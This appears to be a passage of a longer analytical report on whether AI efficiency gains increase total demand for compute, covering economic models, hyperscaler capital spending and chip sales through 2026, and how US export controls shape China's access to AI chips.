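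To connect performance with value, Zhang and Zhang assume that increasing both compute and data by 1% raises capability by 1.3%. They reason that small reductions in error can suddenly produce useful new abilities. That may be true, but they chose the 1.3 figure to represent this idea and did not measure it. In their model, adding compute without more data eventually stops helping. Continued growth in value may therefore depend on whether developers can generate good training data with AI.

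The record of frontier training fits more than one of these cases. According to Epoch AI, training compute grows about fivefold a year, training costs grow 3.5-fold, and efficiency grows roughly threefold. If better algorithms and cheaper chips were the only causes, a power law with an exponent of about 0.46 would produce these rates. But logarithmic growth would fit equally well if B, the commercial value of a given improvement, had grown 3.5-fold a year for other reasons, such as investors' enthusiasm or the success of ChatGPT. Then efficiency gains would have added nothing to training compute.

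### Rivalry between developers

Competition gives developers another reason to reinvest savings, because a model can lose value when customers switch to a better one, even if it hasn't gotten worse. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. In their model, a leader that stops investing loses about 23% of the value of its AI each year. In their simulation, the leader's market share falls from 25% to nearly zero within three years, although a loss of 23% a year would leave about half. That mismatch makes the simulated speed unreliable, though the mechanism is plausible.

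Rivalry alone doesn't produce a Jevons effect. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $10 billion and each wins a share equal to its share of their combined effective compute. Developer 1 then chooses C₁ to maximise

$10 billion × eC₁/(eC₁ + eC₂) − wC₁

The efficiency term e cancels out of the fraction, so each developer's best choice is to spend $2.5 billion on training, however efficient both become. After a tenfold gain, customers get much better models, but neither developer can spend less without losing sales to the other.

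In this example, rivalry keeps compute from falling but doesn't make it rise. Compute would rise only if better models also increased customers' total spending. The example also assumes that both developers get the efficiency gain. If only one becomes ten times as efficient, it wins about 91% of the market, and each developer cuts its training budget to about $0.83 billion because the contest is so uneven.

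### AI as a substitute for labour

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argued that AI could enlarge its market far more than earlier computing products did, because it could do the work that companies now pay people to do. Barnett agreed with sceptics that Jevons's coal example proves little. More efficient water use has often increased consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved money. The outcome for AI depends on how readily buyers replace other things with it when it becomes cheaper.

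The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers replace other goods with AI as AI gets cheaper. If it is above 1, a lower price raises AI's share of total spending, and Barnett calls AI a gross substitute for other goods. If it is below 1, AI is a gross complement, and a lower price reduces its share. As long as AI makes up a small part of total spending, this elasticity is nearly the same as the price elasticity of demand. Barnett's test is therefore close to the test for a Jevons effect, but it also shows that AI's ability to replace workers could determine the result.

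Barnett expected substitution and the performance effect to work together. Better algorithms make large training runs more rewarding, and the resulting models can replace more kinds of work. He pointed out that spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. This refutes the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase.

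Barnett's largest figure is for AI that could do any job. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of US output, and computing hardware about 0.6%. If companies moved all the money they spend on workers to compute, spending on compute would rise 100-fold even without economic growth. He thought such AI would also make the economy grow much faster.

The 100-fold figure requires more than AI that can replace workers. If AI does a $60,000 job with $600 of compute, the company can keep the other $59,400. Its compute spending reaches $60,000 only if it buys 100 times as much work or compute becomes more expensive. Scarce chips could raise the price for a while, because companies would compete for compute until its price approached the value of the work it could do. If chips were plentiful, Barnett's forecast would hold only if people wanted vastly more work once it became cheap.

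Efficiency savings could go into more computing in software and research, where useful projects may never run out. This seems less likely in payroll processing, because a company needs to pay each employee only once a month.

### Methods that help the largest models

Barnett also distinguished between two kinds of algorithmic progress. Some methods improve performance even in the largest training runs. Others mainly help more people reach an existing capability (the access effect). Only the first kind gives a frontier developer a strong reason to train a larger model.

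Distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, mostly belongs to the second kind. Suppose the best existing model took 100 units of compute to train, and distillation lets other developers match it with 10. Their efficiency has risen tenfold. A developer that wants to surpass the best model has no better model to copy, so distillation doesn't change its efficiency or the amount of compute that is best for it to use.

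Distillation may even reduce frontier training. Zhang and Zhang note that it can let others benefit from a developer's investment. If competitors can quickly copy a model, its developer earns less from it and has less reason to pay for a huge training run. But small distilled models are cheap to run, so they could still increase the compute used for inference.

Barnett placed the main innovations of DeepSeek's V3 in the first group. One compresses the model's working record of earlier text to save memory. Another divides work more evenly among the model's specialised parts, known as experts, and a third adds shared experts that process every token. Barnett expected all three to improve performance even in larger runs than anyone had attempted. If so, investors who sold chip shares after DeepSeek's release misjudged what its methods meant for the frontier. But the distinction isn't absolute,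 because smaller developers can use the same methods to build cheaper versions of existing models.

### Computing's falling share of output

Barnett himself raised a counterexample from the history of computing. Between 1945 and 2006, the price of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US output in 2000. That share fell after the dot-com crash, contrary to what the earlier trend would have suggested, and computing grew more slowly than the rest of the economy for most of the next 25 years.

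Barnett suggests that computing was at first a gross substitute for other goods and later became a gross complement. His example is the mobile phone, which created a large new market that smartphones then extended. But someone who already has a good phone gains little from a second. AI would reach a similar limit when nearly everyone had a good chatbot for routine questions. Halving the compute for each answer would then mostly reduce total compute.

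The comparison is limited because computers got cheaper mainly through better chips, not more efficient software. The quantity of computation therefore kept growing even as its share of spending fell. But the falling share suggests that demand was no longer elastic enough for a Jevons effect. If the same savings had come from software that needed fewer operations, total compute would probably have fallen.

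### Signs of saturation in 2026

The number of people using AI is starting to grow more slowly. The Gemini app more than doubled its users in the year to May 2026. By October it had passed 1 billion, a gain of 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That is growth of a little over 50%, and it will have to slow further as the app runs out of new people to reach.

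Token use has not levelled off in the same way. Rijo reports that traffic through Google's developer interfaces grew 40% in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. Dubach puts the figure a year earlier at 7 billion. Developers increasingly use these interfaces to run agents, which can work without a person reading every step. The number of users and their free time therefore limit demand less than they did for phones or video.

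Earlier pauses in growth also turned out to be poor signs of saturation. a16z's *Jevons or Bust*, a newsletter from a venture capital firm that invests in AI, noted that Google's token count grew only 33% in the third quarter of 2025 after doubling in the second. At that rate, it would have risen from 1.3 quadrillion a month to roughly 2.7 quadrillion by May 2026, but it passed 3.2 quadrillion. Use on OpenRouter also stalled several times in 2025 before reaching new highs. The firm has an interest in continued growth, but Google's later figures support its view that the slowdown didn't signal saturation.

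Higher token use doesn't mean buyers will keep spending more, and company spending was already slowing in autumn 2026. In May, Pichai said many companies were using up their annual token budgets. He recommended moving work to a cheaper Google model, which he said could save large customers more than $1 billion a year to reinvest in their businesses. Some may spend the savings on more AI, but he was presenting efficiency as a way to spend less on it.

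Buyers still pay extra for the best models. According to figures Dubach cites, open-weight models account for 19% of the tokens businesses use but only 4% of the spending, while frontier companies receive 69%. If existing models already did everything businesses wanted, more of the money would probably have moved to the cheap ones.

The strongest evidence against early saturation comes from software, where AI now does work that companies used to pay teams to do. Anthropic reports that one tester used Opus 5.5 to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, a job that would have taken an engineering team weeks. This is well beyond what the chatbots do in Barnett's scenario of a saturated market. But software is unusually well suited to agents, because they can check their changes by running tests. Barnett's larger forecast depends on similar progress in occupations where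 mistakes are harder to detect and a person still has to check the work.

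## Spending on chips and data centres since DeepSeek

Demand for AI chips has grown since January 2025, when many investors who sold Nvidia shares expected efficient models to reduce it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend almost three times as much on buildings and equipment in 2026 as they did in 2024, and they still can't get all the chips they want. The investors' prediction was therefore wrong. But spending had been rising about as fast before DeepSeek, so its growth since then doesn't show that efficiency was the cause.

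### The January 2025 share fall

Nvidia's shares fell almost 17% on 27 January 2025, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, as Kahn (2025) reported in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*. DeepSeek had trained a strong model for a reported $5.6 million, and investors worried that other developers would soon need fewer chips. Kahn, like Nadella, thought cheaper AI might instead increase demand for chips.

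Digitopoly identified two fears behind the panic. One was that Nvidia and other suppliers would sell less, and the other was that the data centres technology companies were building would be worth less than the companies had hoped. Sales figures can settle fairly quickly whether the first fear was justified, but the second depends on profits over many years, and investors were still arguing about it in late 2026.

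The companies kept to their plans. Within days, Microsoft confirmed it would spend $80 billion in its financial year to June 2025. In early February, Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced $75 billion for 2025. Amazon said the $26.3 billion it had spent in the last quarter of 2024 was a reasonable guide to its quarterly spending in 2025, which implied about $105 billion for the year. Alphabet had raised its plan to $85 billion by the middle of 2025, according to Wccftech. Over the full year, Alphabet spent $91.5 billion and Amazon spent $134.7 billion.

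### Capital spending in 2025 and 2026

Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, including equipment they acquire through long-term finance leases. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) extends the total to September 2026.

| Period | Capital spending, four companies | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $251 billion | – |
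| 2025 | $416 billion | 66% |
| July to September 2026 | Over $210 billion | 84% |
| January to September 2026 | Over $515 billion | – |
| All of 2026, company forecasts | $720–740 billion | 73–78% |

Dubach puts the total for the first nine months of 2026 at $560 billion, including the software and cloud company Oracle. The five companies spent $230 billion of that in the third quarter, almost four times as much as two years earlier.

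These totals are only an approximate measure of spending on AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery trucks, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026. The totals also leave out some data centres that the companies will use but don't own. Meta, for example, holds a 20% stake in a project in Louisiana and will pay to lease the finished buildings. Accounting choices also change the totals. For the same five companies in 2025, Voronoi gives $448 billion, while Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, which counts new finance leases, gives nearly $500 billion.

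Nvidia's sales have grown even faster. On 17 November 2026, the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 93% of it came from data centres. Anyone who expected DeepSeek's methods to reduce Nvidia's sales was badly wrong. But revenue alone doesn't measure how much compute customers bought. Much of what they paid was profit for Nvidia, whose net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue.

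### From dollars to compute

Epoch AI estimates compute directly from chip sales. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when developers rushed to follow ChatGPT and bought large numbers of Nvidia's new H100 chips, so the main slowdown came before DeepSeek. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

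The estimate fits the spending figures. If companies spend 70% more each year and a dollar buys 49% more computing power, as Epoch AI estimates elsewhere, the compute sold should grow about 2.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets account for about 57% of that growth and cheaper chips for 43%. This check is rough, because some of the money pays for buildings and other companies buy chips too, but it suggests that much of the growth in compute came from better hardware, which is not the kind of efficiency gain the Jevons argument is about.

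Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of chips, measured by computing power, roughly tripled in 2025. By January 2026 it exceeded the equivalent of 15 million H100s, which would need more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

Capacity for running agents has grown faster than these figures suggest. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with measurements of how well each chip runs agents. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a common measure of AI compute, rose only 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity could therefore support about 77% more agent work than a year earlier.

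Newer chips explain much of the difference. A model first reads the input, usually at a pace set by the chip's arithmetic speed. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for every token the chip must fetch the model's parameters and its working record of the earlier text from memory. Agents build up long records, so they benefit a lot from faster memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips, the speed at which they can move data, grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, while their arithmetic capacity grows by a factor of 3.4.

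Li's 4.6-fold figure measures what the chips could do, so we can't tell from it how much agent work people bought or whether they bought it because the price fell.

### Cheaper tokens and more expensive chips

In 2026, token prices fell while chip rental prices rose. Phillips attributes the fall to cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. He concludes that the gap between what AI costs to provide and what customers pay is getting worse. He may be right, but the two price trends alone don't show this, because the number of tokens a chip produces per hour can also change.

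Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and produces a million tokens in that time, which the seller offers at cost. If the rent rises 40%, to $2.80, and the token price halves, to $1 per million, the chip needs to produce 2.8 million tokens an hour for the seller to break even. A smaller model or better software could make that possible.

The amount of compute AI needs also depends on the kind of work people give it. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The estimate was 20 billion with an input of 8,000 tokens per request, but 500 million with 128,000 tokens, which a long coding session can easily reach. Making the input 16 times longer thus cut capacity 40-fold. A company can answer simple questions cheaply on small models while its programmers compete for scarce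 chips to run agents on large ones.

In May 2026, Epoch AI predicted roughly this pattern. Capacity to serve a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of token demand were growing about tenfold. Epoch suggested that large models would become more expensive and everyday users would move to smaller ones. The evidence on demand was weak, though, because it relied heavily on token counts such as Google's, which can grow much faster than compute.

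The shortage was real. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). When rents rise even though suppliers are adding chips quickly, demand must be growing faster than supply at the old price. If efficiency had made chips unnecessary, machines would be idle and rents would be falling.

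But a shortage also depends on how quickly suppliers can expand. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, as the bottleneck in production. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other firms delivered data-centre capacity late. With more memory and faster construction, the same demand might have produced little or no shortage. We also can't infer from a shortage why customers want the chips. They might need them for training as much as for serving cheaper tokens.

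### Growth before and after DeepSeek

Judging DeepSeek's effect requires an estimate of what companies would have spent without it, and growth in the year before is a natural starting point. Based on Platformonomics' growth figures for each company, combined spending by Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division was an estimated $128 billion in 2023, $221 billion in 2024 and $378 billion in 2025. Spending therefore grew about 72% in the year before DeepSeek and 71% in the year after.

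Those rates are nearly identical, but growth differed between companies. It slowed at Microsoft, from 83% to 56%, and sped up at Meta, from 40% to 84%. The 2024 rate may also be a poor baseline for 2025. Part of the growth in 2024 was catching up, because Google had held its spending down for a few years before then and Amazon's cloud division had cut its spending in 2023. Growth might therefore have slowed in 2025 without the news about DeepSeek.

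Microsoft's spending plans may show an effect. In late 2024 it slowed construction, gave up leases on data centres and told investors that its spending growth would ease. It reversed that guidance a quarter later. Cheaper AI could have convinced Microsoft that it would need the capacity after all, which would fit the Jevons argument. But Microsoft was also renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI, which was then planning to expand much faster, and that could explain both the pause and the reversal.

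The response to DeepSeek could also have come later. Google took more than a year after ChatGPT's release to speed up its building substantially, so companies probably decided on much of their 2025 spending before January. In 2026 the four companies raised their spending plans from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July. By then, however, agents and better models had given them other reasons to build.

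A more basic problem with treating DeepSeek as a test is that efficiency was improving both before and after it, so comparing the two periods can't show what spending would have been without those gains. If V3 was roughly on trend, as Amodei argued, it didn't suddenly speed them up. Models had been getting cheaper for years, and January 2025 mainly changed what investors knew about them.

### Better models, rivalry and cash

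Better models are probably the strongest rival explanation. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Customers are paying for some of this growth. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to that quarter, and Microsoft Azure's rose 48%. Companies that once used AI for simple questions can now give it whole programming projects, and many would do so even if token prices had never fallen.

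This explanation partly overlaps with the efficiency one, because more efficient training also produces better models. Growth that would not have happened without efficiency gains counts towards the Jevons argument, but nobody has measured how much of it there is.

Rivalry explains Meta's spending especially well. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can rent their chips to customers, but Meta has no comparable cloud business. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, still wants it to have "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta told investors in October 2026 that its Muse AI took a lot of compute to run, but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta presented this as a path to profit, but still raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion. If Meta spends mainly to keep up with competitors, it might have built just as much had AI been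 getting cheaper more slowly.

Large cash reserves also helped companies fund this spending. In 2021, S&P 500 companies held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capital projects, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom, according to S&P Global (2026). They have since drawn that cash down, partly to pay for AI. The reserves let companies build ahead of demand, but they don't explain why companies chose AI over other investments.

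Over the twelve months to autumn 2026, the four largest spenders generated $62 billion of free cash flow, the money left from their operations after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. If borrowing becomes expensive, spending on chips could slow even if demand for AI keeps growing. Abundant cash could likewise have sped up spending earlier.

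### Overbuilding and the fibre-optic boom

Companies can also spend heavily because they have overestimated demand. *AI Capex Arms Race*, a March 2026 post by Dubach, put direct AI revenue at roughly 15% of AI capital spending. That comparison overstates the gap, because servers usually last several years and can earn money throughout. AI revenue has also grown quickly since the post. But the figure shows how much of the building depended on future customers.

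The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s shows how such a bet can fail. Telecommunications companies laid huge amounts of cable because they expected internet traffic to soar. Engineers then found ways to send many colours of light through a single strand, so each cable could carry far more data. Traffic soared, but capacity grew faster. Prices collapsed, many strands lay unused for years, and Global Crossing, one of the largest builders, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002.

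People used far more bandwidth as it became cheaper, as the Jevons argument would predict, yet many companies that sold it lost their investment. Anyone who judged demand for cable by 1999 spending would have greatly overestimated it. The same could be true of some AI spending, especially since Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

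So far, the main difference is that AI chips are in use. Rents for the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, rose 40% in early 2026, contrary to the warning in Dubach's March post that falling inference costs might leave existing chips stranded before their owners had recovered the cost. The increase is good evidence against a glut at the time, but it can't rule one out when the chips now on order arrive. If there were a glut, AI companies would have less time to wait for demand to catch up, because chips lose value faster than cable, which can carry traffic for decades.

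### The autumn 2026 share falls

In the autumn, investors grew more worried about overbuilding. On 29 October, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, erasing $500 billion of value. Its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its total revenue and earnings had missed forecasts and search growth had slowed. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its annual free cash flow went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% because its results beat expectations.

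On 5 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and possible political obstacles to data centres after the midterm elections. Chip shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November.

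Many investors feared in January 2025 that AI companies would buy too few chips, and by late 2026 that they were buying too many to earn a good return. Share prices fell both times, but neither sell-off measured demand for compute. Nvidia reported record-scale sales less than two weeks after the November fall, and AI companies' chip purchases could keep rising for some time while their shares lose value.

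### How much efficiency added

The effect of efficiency gains on spending is the difference between what companies spent and what they would have spent without those gains. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division spent about $378 billion in 2025. The table compares that with what they might have spent without that year's efficiency gains, using three possible growth rates from 2024.

| Growth without the gains | Spending in 2025 without them | Effect of efficiency |
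|---|---|---|
| 40% | $309 billion | Added about $69 billion |
| 72%, the same as in 2024 | $380 billion | Almost none |
| 90% | $419 billion | Cut about $41 billion |

The first row would support the Jevons argument. Spending might have slowed sharply after the catch-up of 2024 if AI had not become cheaper. It is also possible, as in the last row, that better models and rivalry would have made companies want even more chips if each task had continued to need as much compute as before. Both the spending record and the growth in compute are consistent with every row.

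The growth in spending therefore refutes the sceptical claim that efficient models would make total demand for chips fall. Efficiency may still have held demand below what it would otherwise have been. Because we don't know what demand would have been without the efficiency gains, the claim that they caused the growth is also unproved. If the long-run elasticity of demand is close to 1, as the evidence from buyers suggests, efficiency may have had only a modest effect on total demand in either direction, and better models and competition may have caused most of the growth.

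## From high demand to leverage over chips

High demand makes advanced chips valuable, but it gives a government leverage only if that government can keep a rival from getting enough of them. Compute must still provide an advantage that matters, because withholding chips achieves little if a rival can match the best models without them. A few suppliers must control production, and their governments must be willing to act together. The excluded country must also lack good substitutes, such as domestic chips, smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. Evidence on elasticity and spending doesn't establish whether any of these conditions hold.

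### Who controls the supply

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers want, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. TSMC prints the smallest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. China has some substitute at every stage, though usually a worse one.

| Stage | Main suppliers | What China can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Chips from Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu |
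| Manufacturing | TSMC | SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Stockpiles, and the Chinese company CXMT's efforts to make its own |
| Lithography | ASML | Older deep ultraviolet machines, which need several passes to print small circuits |

Most of these suppliers are outside the United States, so cutting China off requires cooperation from several governments. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, a research note written soon after DeepSeek released R1, describes where that cooperation fell short. Washington made American toolmakers withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines. Japan and the Netherlands restricted spare parts and upgrades but let their companies keep servicing machines already in Chinese factories. Those companies argued that Chinese engineers would quickly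 take over the work if they stopped.

Washington can also put pressure on its allies. Under a provision from December 2024, it claims authority over chipmaking tools made anywhere in the world if they contain a single American chip. But using that authority against allies strains relations with them, so having suppliers in friendly countries gives Washington less control than it might appear to.

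### Heim's case that efficiency makes chips matter more

Lennart Heim, who led compute research at the think tank RAND, became the best-known defender of the leverage claim after DeepSeek's release. He and Ashley Lin defended it in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), and he and Huang made a similar case in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The argument starts from the performance effect: American companies with hundreds of thousands of chips can use DeepSeek's methods to train much stronger models.

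Reasoning models strengthen the case because they give better answers when they use more compute to answer. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* adds that if AI systems start doing the work of employees, compute could determine how many a country can run and how skilled each one is.

More chips also let AI developers run more experiments. Lin and Heim compare training a model to chemistry, where researchers try many mixtures and discard most. Even methods that save chips may take a lot of chips to discover. DeepSeek ran Asia's first cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which it bought before the controls, and reportedly also had 50,000 H800s.

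Chip controls may affect a country's whole AI industry more than they affect any single training run. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies typically spend 60–80% of their compute on inference. A company that is short of chips must choose between serving customers and developing its next model, and it also generates less training data. A shortage would seriously hamper uses that need a lot of compute, such as mass surveillance, but would do less to stop a single user with one copy of a model.

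These arguments show that compute remains useful, which is enough for the leverage claim, but not that it matters more than before. It would matter more only if efficiency gains raised the value of an extra chip, which they don't if a model's value grows as the logarithm of effective compute.

### Two rivals with unequal compute

Suppose one country has 100 units of compute and its rival has 10, and a new method makes both ten times as efficient. The first country can now do what would have taken 1,000 units with the old method, and its rival can do what would have taken 100. The ratio is still 10 to 1, but the rival can now build what only the first country could build before.

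Whether the stronger country has lost anything depends on what it was trying to prevent. If the two countries compete for customers who always choose the better model, only the ratio of their compute matters, and the efficiency gain leaves that unchanged. But if the stronger country wanted to keep its rival from getting a particular weapon-design tool that took 80 units to train, it has failed. It can still withhold capabilities that need between 100 and 1,000 units. Those may be far more important than the old ones or only slightly better, but compute figures don't measure that difference.

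We can also express the ratio as a delay. If methods improve threefold a year and neither country adds chips, the weaker one reaches its rival's present level in about 2.1 years. If both also increase their training compute fivefold a year, as frontier developers have done, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the delay is about ten months. Faster progress therefore shortens the delay even though the ratio stays the same.

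Controls lengthen the delay when they slow the growth of the weaker country's compute. If the stronger country's compute grows fivefold a year and the weaker country's only doubles, a 10-to-1 ratio becomes 25 to 1 after one year and about 63 to 1 after two.

The example assumes that both countries benefit equally from new methods, but DeepSeek publishes its methods while leading American companies keep many of theirs private. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that his company needed four times as much computing power to get comparable results, with a factor of two coming from less efficient use of data. Liang was describing lower efficiency, though Heim and Huang call it a compute disadvantage. If a country had a tenth as many chips as its rival and got a quarter as much from each, it would have one fortieth of the effective compute.

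The price elasticity of demand determines whether efficiency gains raise total demand for compute, and it also affects how much a chip shortage hurts deployment. Suppose a country's users would use 3 million chips at world prices, but controls limit the country to 1 million. After a tenfold efficiency gain, an elasticity of 0.5 would reduce the number of chips they want to about 950,000, so the limit would no longer restrict deployment. An elasticity of 1.5 would raise the number to about 9.5 million and make the shortage much worse. If the long-run elasticity is around 1, as the evidence from buyers suggests, the limit would restrict deployment about as much as before.

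### Whether scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. American engineers with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently. Chinese engineers can't get ahead by adding more hardware, so they look for better methods. When China eventually makes its own leading chips, it will have those methods as well.

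Lin and Heim reply that American companies constantly improve efficiency too, and that a shortage of chips limits the experiments that lead to new methods. They argue that if less compute produced better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. That comparison is not very strong, because start-ups also lack money, data and staff. Brookings can be right that scarcity pushes engineers towards efficiency even if scarcity harms their research overall.

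The better defense of the controls is about timing. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the first controls, issued in October 2022. For DeepSeek's purposes, the H800 performed about as well as the restricted H100, and Washington didn't bar it until October 2023. If Washington had acted faster, DeepSeek might have had to use the H20, whose computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's. V3 is therefore weak evidence of how Chinese developers would cope with a severe shortage.

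Later evidence is more favourable to Brookings. Kumar and Sahu's *From Chips to LLMs* reports that by June 2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips had roughly three times the processing power of Huawei's best chip. Yet a Stanford report they cite found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had fallen from more than 30 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7% in March 2026. Kumar and Sahu conclude that better hardware isn't giving the United States better models, and credit Chinese developers' decision to pursue efficiency.

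Efficiency is probably only part of the explanation, because Chinese developers also used many American chips and trained on the outputs of American models. Even if scarcity produced better methods, American developers can use those methods on far more chips once a Chinese company publishes them.

### Chinese chip production

Rhodium Group accepted that compute still mattered after DeepSeek but questioned other assumptions behind American policy. It questioned whether controls would hold back China's chip production or confine Chinese AI to its home market, whether American dominance would make other countries dependent, and whether American developers could keep rivals from benefiting from their investments. It also doubted that energy demand would grow in line with AI.

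The assumption about chip production matters most for leverage. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, but it can make fairly advanced, 7-nanometre-class chips by passing wafers through older machines several times, as TSMC and Samsung once did. The extra steps produce more defects, but SMIC improves with practice and has state funding to cover losses. Rhodium cited a Financial Times report that the yield (the share of chips that work) of SMIC's line for Huawei's Ascend AI chips had risen from 20% to 40% in a year.

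American officials expected Nvidia's newer chips and TSMC's next manufacturing methods to widen the gap each year, even if SMIC kept improving. SMIC would also have to divide its limited capacity between AI chips and phone processors.

Both sides can point to evidence from 2026. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), which summarises figures from the research firm IDC, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of the year, 86% more than a year earlier. That gave it 28% of the Chinese market, against 34% for Nvidia, whose shipments fell 44%. But these are counts of chips, and a Huawei chip does less work than Nvidia's best. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese suppliers held more than half of the Chinese market by July, while Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

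Analysts disagree about what limits Huawei's output. Kumar and Sahu blame manufacturing, since SMIC's more advanced 5-nanometre process has a yield of only about 20%. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of them for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year, the pieces of silicon from which Huawei builds the chips. But Huawei is shipping only a little over a million chips a year.

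Memory could explain much of the difference. In early 2025, Huawei's Ascend chips depended entirely on high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Washington barred those exports in December 2024, but the press had reported the plan six months earlier, so Huawei had time to stockpile memory. Rhodium thought the stockpile would help Huawei meet its 2025 targets but wouldn't last. If SemiAnalysis is roughly right about wafers, memory may now be a tighter chokepoint than lithography. Lower yields and competing orders for phone chips could also explain some of the difference.

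### How much compute Chinese developers have

Heim and Huang quote Liang as saying, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

China's total compute is hard to measure. Epoch AI found that alleged diversions of chips to China added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the compute that China had legally imported or produced. If all of those diversions happened, China had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the world's stock. Many of the allegations are unproven, and other smuggling has probably gone unnoticed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its estimate as reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

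Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, estimates that this remote access is equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast predates new American restrictions on renting. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

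The strength of Chinese models is therefore weak evidence that developers can do without American chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a US agency began mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. Grunewald also cites Chinese financing filings that show Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings.

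DeepSeek's V4 is better evidence of substitution. DeepSeek worked with Huawei before the launch so that the model would run well on Huawei's chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had their products ready for it on the day of release. V4 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on competitive programming tests and narrowly trailed other leading models on software engineering, though DeepSeek acknowledged that the model was behind on general knowledge. It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, but several sources suggest a mix of Nvidia H800s and Huawei chips.

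Serving V4 to a whole country is harder than building it. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so it has to be split across many chips that constantly exchange data. Chinese clusters have slower connections than Nvidia's, and chips running a large model can spend up to half their time on communication. Adding Huawei chips may therefore let DeepSeek serve fewer additional users than the chips' individual speed suggests. This is Kumar and Sahu's outside assessment, but it supports Heim's view that controls limit deployment more than they limit the quality of the best model.

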